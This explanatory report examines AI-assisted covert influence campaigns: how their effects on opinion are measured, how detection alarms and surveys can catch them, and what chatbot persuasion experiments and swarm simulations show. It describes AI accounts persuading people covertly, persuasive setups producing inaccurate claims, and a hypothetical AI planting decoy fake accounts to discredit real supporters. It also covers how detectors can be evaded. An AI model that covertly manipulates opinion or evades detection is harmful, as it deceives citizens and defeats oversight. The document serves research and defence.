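Americans had their own reasons to object to data centres, including electricity prices, water use and doubts about who would benefit. Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's investigations of covert campaigns, told reporters, "The debate existed already." A Harvard/MIT poll found that 32 percent of Americans opposed data centres in their area and 40 percent supported them, according to Axios' *China-linked operatives used ChatGPT to influence data centers debate* (2026), but one poll can't show whether opposition had grown, or why.

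Nearly three months later, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, and that about 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, complains that politicians were already describing this as 200,000 Chinese accounts manufacturing opposition to data centres, which exaggerates the number a thousandfold. X did not say how much attention the 200 accounts had received. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, reconstructed some of their activity and found that they had essentially no audience.

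Covert campaigns commonly get little engagement. DiResta helped analyse six Chinese and Iranian networks that targeted the 2022 midterm elections. The networks posted 705,864 tweets, 84 percent of which got no likes. DiResta warns against treating evidence of effort as evidence of impact.

Both companies that exposed the data-centre accounts have an interest in the dispute, because they need data centres themselves. But that makes OpenAI's finding more credible in one respect, since a company trying to discredit its opponents would have had reason to exaggerate the campaign's influence.

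### Did the bots go quiet?

Between 7 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones struck three data centres belonging to the Russian technology company Yandex. Social media users soon claimed that accounts supporting the German party AfD, Donald Trump's MAGA movement and the British party Reform UK had gone silent, and took this as evidence that the accounts were Russian. Six of the most popular posts drew 6.3 million views.

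The idea behind the claim was reasonable, since thousands of accounts run from one building should stop posting if it loses power, but the evidence was poor. Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* traced the most popular chart to a dashboard of internet traffic. The chart showed automated traffic from Yandex's network falling to 0.4 percent of its recent peak, but most of that traffic comes from the software that indexes web pages for Yandex's search engine, not from social media accounts. One post put Reform UK's logo beside the chart, which contained no data about the party.

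Graphika, a company that maps online communities, then counted posts. AfD-related accounts published 40,365 on Sunday 11 October, 4 percent fewer than the 42,040 a week earlier. In the previous 11 weeks, the Sunday total had risen or fallen by as much as 38 percent. None of the communities named in the claims had lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters. The clearest declines were in Russian-speaking communities.

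This shows that there was no evidence for the mass silence claimed in the viral posts, and so no reason to call the people in those communities bots. Some Russian accounts may still have been active there, since an operator could have used servers elsewhere or written posts in advance.

An earlier mistake lasted much longer. In 2017, the Alliance for Securing Democracy, a project based at the German Marshall Fund in Washington, launched a public dashboard called Hamilton 68. It showed the hashtags used by about 600 Twitter accounts that the alliance linked to Russian influence, but the alliance did not publish the list of accounts. Journalists and politicians often cited the dashboard as evidence that Russian bots were behind a hashtag or argument.

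Twitter's staff worked out which accounts were on the list and concluded that many belonged to ordinary people, mostly American conservatives. Their internal emails became public in January 2023. The dashboard's creators replied that they had never said all the accounts were bots or under Russian control, and that some belonged to people who simply repeated Russian themes. This was true, but it meant that the dashboard could not support the claims people based on it. Outsiders could not check whose accounts were being tracked because the list was secret.

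### What could establish cause?

Random assignment made it possible to test for cause in the basic income experiment. In a real campaign, nobody randomly assigns who sees the posts, but a platform could do something similar by hiding suspected campaign posts from a random half of its users and surveying both halves. The platform would then be knowingly showing suspected propaganda to the other half, which would be hard to justify if it could remove the posts for everyone.

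Without random assignment, the best option is a panel survey linked to records of what each respondent saw. Researchers studying the Russian campaign of 2016 combined survey answers with Twitter data in this way. If the first interviews take place before the campaign begins, researchers can use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in opinion among people who saw the posts with the change among people who didn't.

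Its weakness is that campaigns don't choose their audiences at random. Suppose the campaign against the audit law aims at people who already distrust the government, and reaches half of them. A scandal at the audit agency breaks at the same time and affects distrustful people most. Support might change like this:

| Group | Share of adults | Support before | Support after | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
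| Distrustful, saw the posts | 10% | 40% | 19% | 21 points |
| Distrustful, did not see them | 10% | 40% | 21% | 19 points |
| Everyone else | 80% | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| All adults | 100% | 60% | 48% | 12 points |

A single survey at the end would show 19 percent support among people who saw the posts and 51 percent among those who didn't. Attributing the whole 32-point gap to the campaign would be a serious error, because much of it existed before the campaign started.

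Comparing changes in support is better but still misleading. Support fell by 21 points among people who saw the posts and by 11 among those who didn't, which suggests an effect of 10 points. The true effect in this example is two points, which we find only by comparing distrustful people who saw the posts with distrustful people who didn't. Since the posts reached a tenth of adults, they caused 0.2 points of the 12-point national fall.

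A real researcher would not know in advance to match people on distrust, but could check whether the two groups' opinions were moving in parallel before the campaign. If distrustful people had already been turning against the law faster for a year, a later difference between the groups would be weak evidence of a campaign. This check requires several surveys from before the campaign, and it can't rule out a new event that affects one group more than the other.

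Researchers can also look for a dose-response relationship. If the posts changed minds, people who saw 200 of them should usually have shifted further than people who saw 20. But recommendation systems show people more of what they already watch, so someone who was losing faith in the audits for other reasons would also see more posts attacking them. The comparison is more convincing when something unrelated to people's views changes how many posts they see. An outage that cut off the campaign in only some regions would be ideal, provided that researchers measured the posts people saw rather than search engine traffic.

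Another test is to ask the same panel about topics the campaign never mentioned, such as road tolls or vaccination rules. If people who saw the posts had also turned against those, the likely explanation would be a general loss of trust in government. The test only works with topics that the rival explanation would affect. A scandal might change people's views of other regulators, but it would not change their favourite sport, so asking about sport would not help.

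False claims that the campaign invented could be even more revealing. If the fake accounts made up a story about an auditor who took a bribe in a particular hotel, anyone who believes the story must have got it from the campaign, directly or through other people. Their belief would be good evidence of exposure, but it wouldn't show that the story changed anyone's view of the law. Some people would believe it because they already disliked the auditors.

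When no survey is available, researchers can try to estimate influence from posts alone. *Political Narratives in the 2024 Moldovan Presidential Election* (2026) applies a statistical model to data from X, Facebook and Reddit to estimate how exposure to other users' views affected people. Such a model has to separate influence from the tendency of like-minded people to follow each other. It also covers only what people post, which may not match how they vote.

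Romania shows how much evidence is usually missing. Pop-Eleches' survey was well timed but questioned people only once, and the published findings do not link their answers to what they had watched on TikTok. *The Great Data Standoff* (2025), a study of researchers' access to platform data, still describes the evidence on TikTok use in the election as preliminary. Investigators may eventually establish who paid whom, but it is probably too late to measure how many votes the campaign won.

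### Why most alarms would be false

Investigating what caused a shift in opinion takes months, so investigators need a way to choose which topics to examine. Suppose a monitoring centre tracks 100,000 topics, and one in 1,000 is the target of a covert campaign. Its alarm catches 80 percent of the targeted topics and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest, which would be impressive for a real detector.

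The alarm would sound for 80 of the 100 campaigns. It would also sound for 5 percent of the other 99,900 topics, or 4,995 of them. Only 80 of the 5,075 alarms would be correct, a precision of about 1.6 percent. An investigator who checked ten alarms a day would find a campaign about once a week.

The centre could wait for a second signal before investigating. For example, it might require both a cluster of coordinated accounts and an unusual shift in the polls. If the second signal is equally accurate and independent of the first, precision rises to about 20 percent:

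| Evidence required | Campaigns caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal | 80 | 4,995 | 1.6% |
| Two independent signals | 64 | 250 | 20% |
| Three independent signals | 51 | 12 | 80% |
| Two signals that often share false alarms | 64 | 2,498 | 2.5% |

The price is that the centre misses more campaigns. With three signals, almost half would escape.

Independence here means that an innocent topic flagged by one signal is no more likely than any other innocent topic to be flagged by the next, which is rarely true. When a scandal breaks, thousands of people share the same article within minutes, the story spreads suddenly, and polls move. A coordination detector, a narrative tracker and a survey could all flag the topic because of the same scandal. If the second signal flags half of the topics that the first falsely flagged, it adds almost no evidence, as the last row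 of the table shows.

Detectors that use different signals may also miss the same campaigns. An operator careful enough to vary the wording of posts will probably vary their timing too. When a wording detector misses a campaign, a timing detector could therefore be less likely to catch it than its overall score suggests.

Combining different kinds of evidence is therefore better than adding another detector that analyses the same posts. A scandal makes people share articles, but it doesn't make anyone secretly pay influencers or ask ChatGPT to write posts in the voice of a mother in Ohio. Suppose investigators could find direct evidence of such acts in half of real campaigns and would mistakenly find it in only one innocent topic in 1,000. Checking the centre's 5,075 alarms for this evidence would leave about 40 real campaigns and five false alarms, a precision of 89 percent.

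All these figures depend on the guess that one topic in 1,000 involves a covert campaign. If the true rate were one in 100, a single alarm would be right about 14 percent of the time. Campaigns are probably more common around a close election in a country that a hostile neighbour cares about than around a typical topic, so the same alarm deserves more attention there.

### The cost of calling citizens bots

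Each of those 4,995 false alarms would involve real people arguing about something. Some groups would be suspected more often than others, since Antonakaki and Ioannidis found that a detector's false positives fell unevenly across political perspectives.

An accusation can do harm even when the campaign is real. In *OpenAI says China launched influence campaign to shape US attitudes*, Nickel, Khorram and Wendler (2026) expected OpenAI's findings to fuel claims by Republicans and supporters of AI that foreigners were meddling in the data-centre debate. A local council could use such claims as an excuse to ignore residents who were worried about their bills. By contrast, John Moolenaar, who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on China, condemned the campaign but accepted that there were "legitimate questions about data centers" (House China Select Committee, *Moolenaar*, 2026). DiResta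 warns against repeating the error of some on the left who dismissed opponents as Russian bots after 2016.

People falsely accused of being bots may reasonably trust the next warning less, even if it is correct. A campaign's operator could exploit this. For example, an AI that wanted to defeat the audit law could run clumsy fake accounts in support of it, let investigators find them, and leave the public believing that all the law's supporters were fake.

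Staying silent can also do harm. The court annulled Romania's presidential election two days before the runoff, which was due on 8 December. A rigorous study of whether TikTok had changed votes would have taken far longer, and if the authorities had waited for one, the country might have had a new president before it was finished.

Different responses to a suspected campaign require different levels of proof. A platform needs only good evidence that accounts are fake to remove them, and a prosecutor can charge someone over undeclared campaign payments without showing that they won any votes. Cancelling an election discards millions of sincere votes, so it should require much stronger evidence, including evidence that the campaign could have decided the result. The Venice Commission considers cancellation justified only "under very exceptional circumstances".

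Public warnings can do less damage if they are precise. OpenAI said what the data-centre accounts had posted, who probably ran them, and that it had found no meaningful spread. X gave the number of accounts but not the size of their audience, which left politicians to guess how many people the accounts had reached.

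## How far can an AI campaign move a population's opinion?

Nobody knows how many votes the Romanian campaign won, but researchers can measure how much a message changes people's opinions in experiments where they control who receives it. The effect on a whole population also depends on how long the change lasts and how many people the campaign reaches.

### One conversation

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest experiments, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Nearly 77,000 British adults rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a chatbot that argued for it, and rated it again. They used 19 language models and 707 issues, and compared the results with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people about 9 points towards the chatbot's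 position.

Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people's opinions about 7 points, and having a conversation with the same model moved them about 10. The 7-point figure is more relevant to most known covert campaigns, which publish posts and rarely hold conversations. Even that figure may be too high for social media, because participants had to read the whole message, while people scrolling through a feed can skip a post.

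Hackenburg and colleagues tested several ways to make the chatbots more persuasive:

| Change | Extra effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive of 12 or more possible replies, open-weight models | 2.3 |
| The same, models from leading companies | 0.6 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Tailoring the argument to the person | 0.4 |

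Researchers trained a second model on about 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change someone's mind most, then used it to pick replies. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to 9, making it as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator could run such a model privately, so the most persuasive models are not available only through companies that keep logs.

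The chatbots were most persuasive when they made many checkable claims. Most of these claims were accurate, but the most persuasive setups were less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the best techniques would move people's opinions by 16 points, with about 30 percent of the claims inaccurate. The inaccuracy was probably a side effect, since telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

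Presidential votes are harder to change. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment, published in *Nature* by Lin and colleagues, in which more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100, and by more among people who had opposed that candidate. In a similar experiment on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs, the effect was at least 10 points, probably because most people had thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

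Chatbots are now more persuasive than skilled humans in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, competed with AI models to change people's views on British policies. The AI moved people's views about 14 points more than a chat about a non-political topic did, and 4.6 points more than the debaters did. It lost its advantage over debaters who had trained against it when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as those debaters. AI accounts that post short comments on social media might therefore be no more persuasive than skilled people, though far cheaper.

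### What remains later

Much of the effect fades within weeks:

| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday chatbot that favoured social media (Velez and colleagues) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| GPT-4o on British political issues (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025) | 1 month | 36–42% |
| Harris or Trump chatbot (Lin and colleagues) | 1 month | About a third |
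| AI against human experts (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) | 5–10 months | 14% |

The last row comes from a follow-up survey in September 2026, which 2,782 people answered. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error of about 1.5 points. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

This is good evidence that a single conversation can have a small lasting effect on attitudes, but its effect on behaviour may not last. In another of the 2026 experiments, the AI persuaded people to give 21 pence more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, compared with 7 pence more for professional fundraisers. About four and a half months later, Hackenburg and colleagues offered these people a new bonus and found no remaining effect. They also cite *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) as evidence that success at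 changing attitudes does not necessarily predict success at changing behaviour.

### Points on a scale and people who change sides

Opinion polls usually report how many people support something, so a campaign changes their results only when it moves people from one side to the other. A 10-point move on a scale from 0 to 100 therefore does not mean that 10 percent of people changed sides.

Suppose 600 of every 1,000 people support the audit law, meaning that they rate it above 50, and a campaign lowers everyone's rating by 10 points. The result depends on where the supporters started:

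| Supporters' ratings before the campaign | Supporters who change sides | Support afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| All above 70 | 0 | 60% |
| Spread evenly from 50 to 100 | 120 | 48% |
| Half of them between 50 and 60 | 300 | 30% |

The same average movement could leave the poll unchanged or halve support for the law. A 10-point average could also mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that a fifth of people moved 50 and the rest did not move.

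In the basic income experiment by Velez and colleagues, one openly persuasive conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12 percent of its length, but it shifted support for the government paying everyone $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. Many people had probably started near the middle, because few Americans have firm views on basic income.

In the contest with human experts, 48 percent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human. However, the debaters had chosen the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, which an operator who wanted to change opinion on abortion could not do.

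### Why the effects shrink outside experiments

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Researchers running a survey experiment guarantee the first step by paying participants for their attention, while a real campaign has to find people willing to discuss politics with a chatbot. Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional campaigning was still much easier to scale than persuasion by chatbot.

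In a direct comparison by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion by a chatbot shifted support for the monthly payment by about 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21. Low exposure explains only part of this difference. Among people who had at least one covertly persuasive conversation because of the experiment, the estimated effect was still a fifth of the open conversation's.

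The covert messages were also brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). Knowing this could have made them more sceptical or more attentive, so it is hard to say whether it raised or lowered the effect.

Another difference is that nobody in the experiments argued the other side. Someone who hears a chatbot attack the audit law may later hear a friend or a newspaper defend it. Vargiu and Nai note that real political debate contains many competing messages, and put the effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven leading models changed attitudes more than standard campaign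 advertisements did, but it also used survey experiments.

Olejnik (2026), in *Weaponising AI*, expects every side in an election to use AI eventually, which would cancel out some of any one side's advantage. But an obscure issue, such as a technical rule about safety audits, might have few active defenders, and most people would have no firm opinion about it. A covert campaign against such a rule could therefore have a larger effect than one about a presidential candidate.

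### How many people a campaign reaches

DiResta distinguishes producing propaganda from persuading people with it. Generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of influence campaigns, but more and better posts do not change opinion if hardly anyone reads them. The essay *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* similarly argues that researchers have focused too much on how persuasive each message is.

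The best evidence on reach comes from the Russian operation of 2016. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) repeatedly surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users and recorded which posts appeared in their feeds. They estimated that at least 32 million Americans could have seen posts from the Russian accounts.

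That figure makes the campaign sound much bigger than it was for most people. One percent of respondents accounted for 70 percent of the exposure, and 10 percent accounted for 98 percent. In the last month before the election, the average respondent's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 35 from politicians and 106 from national news organisations. The median respondent had no Russian posts in any given week.

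The operation also mostly reached people who already agreed with it. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many of its posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents did. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarisation or voting.

This is strong evidence against a large effect on the average Twitter user, but much weaker evidence about the most exposed people. One percent of the sample is only about 15 people, too few to detect anything but a dramatic change. The study also could not measure effects on Facebook or on what journalists chose to cover.

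According to CSIS's *Tapping into America's Distaste for Forever Wars*, narratives from Iranian accounts received an estimated 224 million views after the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in 2025, but only about 126,000 engagements, or roughly one for every 1,800 views. The view count doesn't show how many different people saw the posts, because a few heavy users could account for most of the views.

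Some campaigns reach well beyond their own accounts. In the article by Jackson and Hendrix, the Clemson researchers describe tracking 11 invented stories that Zelenskyy had bought luxury goods. In the week after each story appeared, an average of about 8 percent of posts on X about Zelenskyy were about that story. The researchers could measure this because the stories contained words that people had not used about Zelenskyy before, such as "Cartier".

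A count like this can include people who mocked or debunked the story, so it measures attention better than belief. Attention alone could still achieve an operator's goal. One of the researchers, Darren Linvill, pointed out that politicians may treat what people talk about as a sign of what they believe. A legislature could drop the audit law because of an apparent public outcry, even if support for the law had not changed.

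### From individuals to a whole country

A rough estimate of the national effect multiplies the share of people a campaign reaches by its effect on each of them and by the share of the effect that remains. The table uses the 21-point effect from the basic income experiment, and assumes that 40 percent of it remains after a month and 14 percent after five to ten months:

| Adults who have one persuasive conversation | Shift in national support at once | After a month | After five to ten months |
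|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2 points | 0.1 points | 0.03 points |
| 10% | 2.1 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 100% | 21 points | 8 points | 3 points |

Lowering support for the audit law from 60 to 48 percent would require 57 percent of adults to have such a conversation shortly before the poll. If the conversations took place a month earlier, even reaching every adult would not be enough.

These figures are probably too high for most issues. In the experiment, the chatbot always argued against the person's existing view, while a real campaign would waste many conversations on people who already agreed with it. The persistence figures come from attitude scales, and people who had only just changed sides might change back sooner.

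A covert slant in an everyday chatbot would reach more people but affect each one less. If a third of adults used the chatbot for eight weeks and it had the effect Velez and colleagues found, national support would shift by about 0.3 points. That would be negligible for most purposes but could decide an election as close as the contest for second place in Romania.

Single conversations therefore seem unlikely to move a country by 12 points. To do that, a campaign would probably need repeated contact with much of the population, or help from events and sincere supporters.

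### Could AI swarms do better?

Schroeder and colleagues believe the 2016 Russian operation is a poor guide to what AI swarms could do. People ran its accounts, which limited how often they could post and how quickly they could learn from failures. A swarm would not have those limits.

They mainly argue that swarms could create synthetic consensus, the false impression that a view is widely held. Someone who ignores one stranger's attack on the audit law might take it seriously after seeing thirty apparently unconnected people agree. The experiments with single conversations did not test this, so their results could underestimate a swarm's effect, though a swarm would still have to get its posts in front of people.

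The evidence on adaptation is better. Picking the best of at least 12 replies made models from leading companies only 0.6 points more persuasive, which suggests that such selection helps little when models are already persuasive. But a swarm could test far more variations, including different topics and personas. The Zurich researchers' Reddit experiment also suggests that covert AI accounts can persuade people in a real forum, at least when those people have asked for opposing arguments.

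Constant presence could matter more, because it would counteract fading. Olejnik calls this an "always-on campaign" and argues that a single laptop could run one cheaply. Suppose each conversation moves someone 10 points, 40 percent of the effect remains after each month, and the person has one conversation a month. Just before each new conversation, the total remaining effect would approach:

10 × (0.4 + 0.4² + 0.4³ + …) = 10 × 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 6.7 points

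The total would rise to 16.7 points just after each conversation. It could be higher, because the experiments suggest that the effect fades more slowly after the first month. But the calculation assumes that the tenth conversation works as well as the first, which is doubtful because someone who has already heard the best arguments may get bored or suspicious.

Researchers have little evidence on whether the effects of repeated persuasion accumulate. The weekly surveys in the basic income experiment showed no clear sign of this, but most users had only a few relevant conversations. Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Persuasion* that the effect of one short article or video could last up to a week. They calculated that detecting a cumulative effect from several would require an unrealistic number of people. *Talk2AI* (2026) offers data on 770 Italian adults who talked to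 AI systems in four separate waves, but that is a small sample for studying cumulative effects.

### What simulations can show

Releasing a hostile swarm into a real population would be unethical, so some researchers test swarms on simulated people. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) had language models play 200 people, using the posting histories of real Reddit users. They added 80 AI agents that argued against the majority view and ran the discussion for 50 rounds.

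| Topic | Position the agents promoted | Support for it without the agents | Support for it with the agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalism | Against | 2% | 35% |
| Brexit | In favour | 8% | 30% |
| Abortion | Against | 8% | 20% |
| Feminism | Against | 0% | 0.5% |

In further tests on abortion, 5 or 20 agents had no detectable effect, and the first signs of an effect appeared with 40. When the researchers removed 80 agents, opposition to abortion ended up only 1 point higher than it would have been without them if the agents left after 10 rounds, but 5.5 points higher if they left after 30. If real communities behaved like this, some of a swarm's effect would remain even if it left before anyone noticed it.

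These shifts are much larger than any in the field experiments, but there is little reason to expect them in real populations. The simulated people were language models, which may shift under repeated arguments more easily than humans do, and they had no jobs, friends or outside news. The results also seem to depend heavily on the setup. In a separate test with 50 simulated people, a single agent whose posts everyone could see raised opposition from 10 to 43 percent, nearly as large a change as 80 agents caused among 200 simulated people on the topic of capitalism.

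A ratio of 40 agents to 200 people would also be hard to match on a large platform. A community of a million active users would need 200,000 agents, far more than the 5,000 to 11,000 active accounts that Two Six Technologies counted on X for Russia or China. But a local group of 200 would need only 40, so a swarm might do better to concentrate on a few small communities whose members have influence elsewhere.

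*IO Factory* (Schroeder, 2026) simulated campaigns with up to 100,000 agents and recorded which messages each simulated person saw and how their beliefs changed. Schroeder set the rules for how beliefs could change, so even at this scale the results show what follows from those rules and cannot show whether real people would respond the same way.

Simulations are more useful for comparing tactics and testing detectors, because the researcher knows which accounts belong to the campaign and can change one thing at a time, such as how often they post. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that simulation may be the only reliable way to study how swarms behave before someone uses one. It could help platforms prepare for tactics they have not yet seen, even if it cannot predict how many people those tactics would persuade.

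## How much must opinion move before anyone could tell?

Every survey has some sampling error, so it cannot reliably detect a small enough shift in opinion. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a survey design would usually register as statistically significant. Pollsters can compare it with the shift a campaign could plausibly cause to judge whether they have a chance of noticing that campaign.

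### Comparing two surveys

Suppose a pollster asks *n* people whether they support the audit law, and later asks *n* people again. The minimum detectable change is:

2.8 × √(2σ²(1 − ρ) ÷ *n*)

Here σ² is the variance of people's answers, which measures how much they differ. If each supporter counts as 1 and everyone else as 0, the variance is the share of supporters times the share of everyone else. It is largest when people split evenly, at 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Averaging *n* answers divides the variance by *n*. The 2 is there because both surveys have sampling error.

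Here ρ is the correlation between people's first and second answers. Two fresh samples contain different people, so ρ is 0. In a panel, the same people answer twice, so much of the sampling error is the same both times. If the panel includes too many supporters at first, it will probably still include too many later, and subtracting one result from the other removes most of the excess. On an evenly split question, a ρ of 0.8 means that one person in ten gives a different answer the second time.

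The 2.8 comes from two conventions. The first is the threshold for significance, which is measured in standard errors. The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error, and here it is the square root in the formula. Researchers usually call a change significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because sampling luck alone would produce a change that large only 5 percent of the time. But if the true change were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all surveys would underestimate it and miss the threshold. The second convention addresses this problem. MDRC's *Why Estimates Below the Minimum Detectable Effect Can Be Statistically Significant* explains that researchers typically want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change. For that, the true change must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, and 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8.

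Chen and colleagues describe 130 million people as roughly half of all American adults, which implies about 260 million in total. For an evenly split question, the formula then gives:

| Design | Standard error | Minimum detectable change | Net number of American adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two fresh samples of 1,000 | 2.2 points | 6.3 points | 16 million |
| Panel of 1,000, ρ = 0.8 | 1.0 points | 2.8 points | 7 million |
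| Panel of 10,000, ρ = 0.8 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 2.3 million |

Even with the panel of 10,000, the pollster might well miss a campaign that turned two million more Americans against the audit law than for it.

Polls sometimes detect smaller changes. With two fresh samples of 1,000, a true change of three points would produce a significant result about 27 percent of the time. A researcher who cares only about a fall can use a lower significance threshold of 1.65 standard errors, as Bloom (1995) did when testing whether programmes had positive effects. This reduces the smallest reliably detectable change from 2.8 standard errors to about 2.5, but the researcher then can't count a rise as significant, however large.

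### What the formula leaves out

These figures are optimistic because they assume simple random samples. Pew Research Center has to weight its answers, and its survey of 10,091 people in May 2026 was only about as precise as a simple random sample of 4,900. At that size, the minimum detectable change rises from 0.9 points to 1.3, which is more than three million adults. Interviewing more people can also improve precision less than expected. An earlier survey of 3,524 members of Pew's panel had a margin of error of 1.8 points, and the May survey, with almost three times as many people, still had a margin of 1.4.

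Panels also lose members. Kolenikov and Angeles (2006), in *On Reuse of Clusters in Repeated Studies*, show that if only a share π of the sample is the same people in both surveys, 1 − ρ in the formula becomes 1 − πρ. If a panel of 1,000 replaced 12 percent of its members between surveys, its minimum detectable change would rise from 2.8 to 3.4 points.

Comparing surveys within one series cancels out constant errors, but not errors that change between surveys. Pollsters can introduce changing errors themselves through how they weight responses. Clinton (2024) weighted one poll in several defensible ways, and Kamala Harris's lead over Donald Trump ranged from 0.9 to 9 points. Pollsters who kept the same method would avoid most of this problem, but a change of method could create an apparent shift larger than any figure in the table.

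A more basic limitation is that real opinion moves for ordinary reasons. Suppose news and scandals typically move support for the audit law by 1.5 points between surveys. A campaign would then have to move support by about 4.3 points to stand out from both the sampling error and the usual movement in a panel of 10,000, and by 4.2 points even in an infinitely large panel. Larger samples therefore help a pollster show that opinion has changed, but not that the change is unusual.

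### A hundred topics at once

Nobody knows in advance which opinions a campaign will target, so a monitoring centre would have to track many. If it tested 100 topics at the 5 percent level and opinion had not moved on any of them, it would still expect about five false alarms in every round of surveys.

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the topics, so that each one has to pass a test at the 0.05 percent level. The chance of any false alarm in a round is then at most 5 percent. The threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.48 standard errors, and the multiplier in the formula from 2.8 to 4.3. Every minimum detectable change therefore grows by about half:

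| Design | One topic | 100 topics |
|---|---|---|
| Two fresh samples of 1,000 | 6.3 points | 9.7 points |
| Panel of 1,000 | 2.8 points | 4.3 points |
| Panel of 10,000 | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |

A panel of 1,000 people that had an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2.8-point change would now have a 25 percent chance. Getting back to 80 percent would take about 2,400 people.

The penalty grows slowly after that. Tracking 10,000 topics would make the original figures almost twice as large. The practical obstacle would be that nobody will answer 10,000 questions, and splitting them among different people leaves fewer answers to each.

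### Adding up small changes

A pollster who compares only two surveys ignores the results of any surveys between them. If support for the audit law falls by 0.2 points a month, the decline from one survey to the next will be too small to notice, but a long run of slightly low results is unlikely to be due to chance.

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up this kind of evidence. Factories use it to notice when a machine drifts out of adjustment. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) credits the method to statistician E. S. Page and explains that its use of past observations helps most when the change is small. The older Shewhart chart, by contrast, signals only when a single result is extreme.

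To use a CUSUM chart with monthly samples of 1,000 fresh people, a pollster would follow these steps:

1. Use earlier surveys to establish the normal level of support and the typical error of one survey, which is about 1.6 points for an evenly split question.
2. Each month, calculate how far support is below the normal level and divide by 1.6.
3. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that ordinary small dips do not build up.
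4. Add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, reset it to zero.
5. Raise the alarm when the total exceeds 5.

The values 0.5 and 5 are the ones that *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on quality control, uses in its main example. With a steady fall of 0.2 points a month and no sampling luck either way, the chart would develop like this:

| Month | Fall so far | Fall ÷ 1.6 | Added to the total | Running total |
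|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.6 points | 0.38 | Nothing | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 points | 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 6 | 1.2 points | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 9 | 1.8 points | 1.14 | 0.64 | 1.93 |
| 12 | 2.4 points | 1.52 | 1.02 | 4.61 |
| 13 | 2.6 points | 1.64 | 1.14 | 5.75 |

The alarm sounds after 13 months, although sampling error could move it by a few months either way. At the same pace, support would take 31 months to fall 6.3 points, the drop needed to detect a change by comparing two such surveys. The CUSUM chart is faster partly because it uses more data, with 13,000 interviews across 13 monthly surveys.

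Larger or more frequent surveys detect a shift sooner. Surveying 1,000 people every three months would take about 18 months to detect it, by which time support would have fallen by 3.6 points. Surveying 10,000 people every month would take about six months, and support would have fallen by 1.2 points.

The textbook chapter also compares CUSUM with the Shewhart chart for sudden shifts. By its figures, if support in these surveys dropped by 1.6 points and stayed there, CUSUM would need about 10 surveys on average to detect the drop and the Shewhart chart would need 44. For a sudden drop of 4.7 points, the Shewhart chart would be slightly faster, needing 2.0 surveys to CUSUM's 2.6. Gradual drifts may call for a different method. *Comparisons of control schemes for monitoring the means of processes* tested five charts on such drifts and found that one designed to detect steady trends performed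 best overall when false alarms had to be very rare.

If support never moved, a CUSUM chart with these settings would raise a false alarm about once every 465 surveys, or 39 years of monthly polling. Tracking 100 topics would produce one every four or five months. By a standard approximation, raising the limit from 5 to about 9.6 would bring the rate for all 100 topics together back to one every 39 years. This would delay the alarm for the slow drift only slightly, from 13 months to 16.

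These calculations assume that the pollster knows the normal level of support. With only one earlier survey of 1,000 people, the assumed level could easily be 1.6 points too high. Every later result would then look slightly low, and the chart would raise a false alarm after about ten months on average. Averaging two years of monthly surveys would reduce the typical error to about 0.3 points, but someone would have to start asking about safety audits two years before the campaign began.

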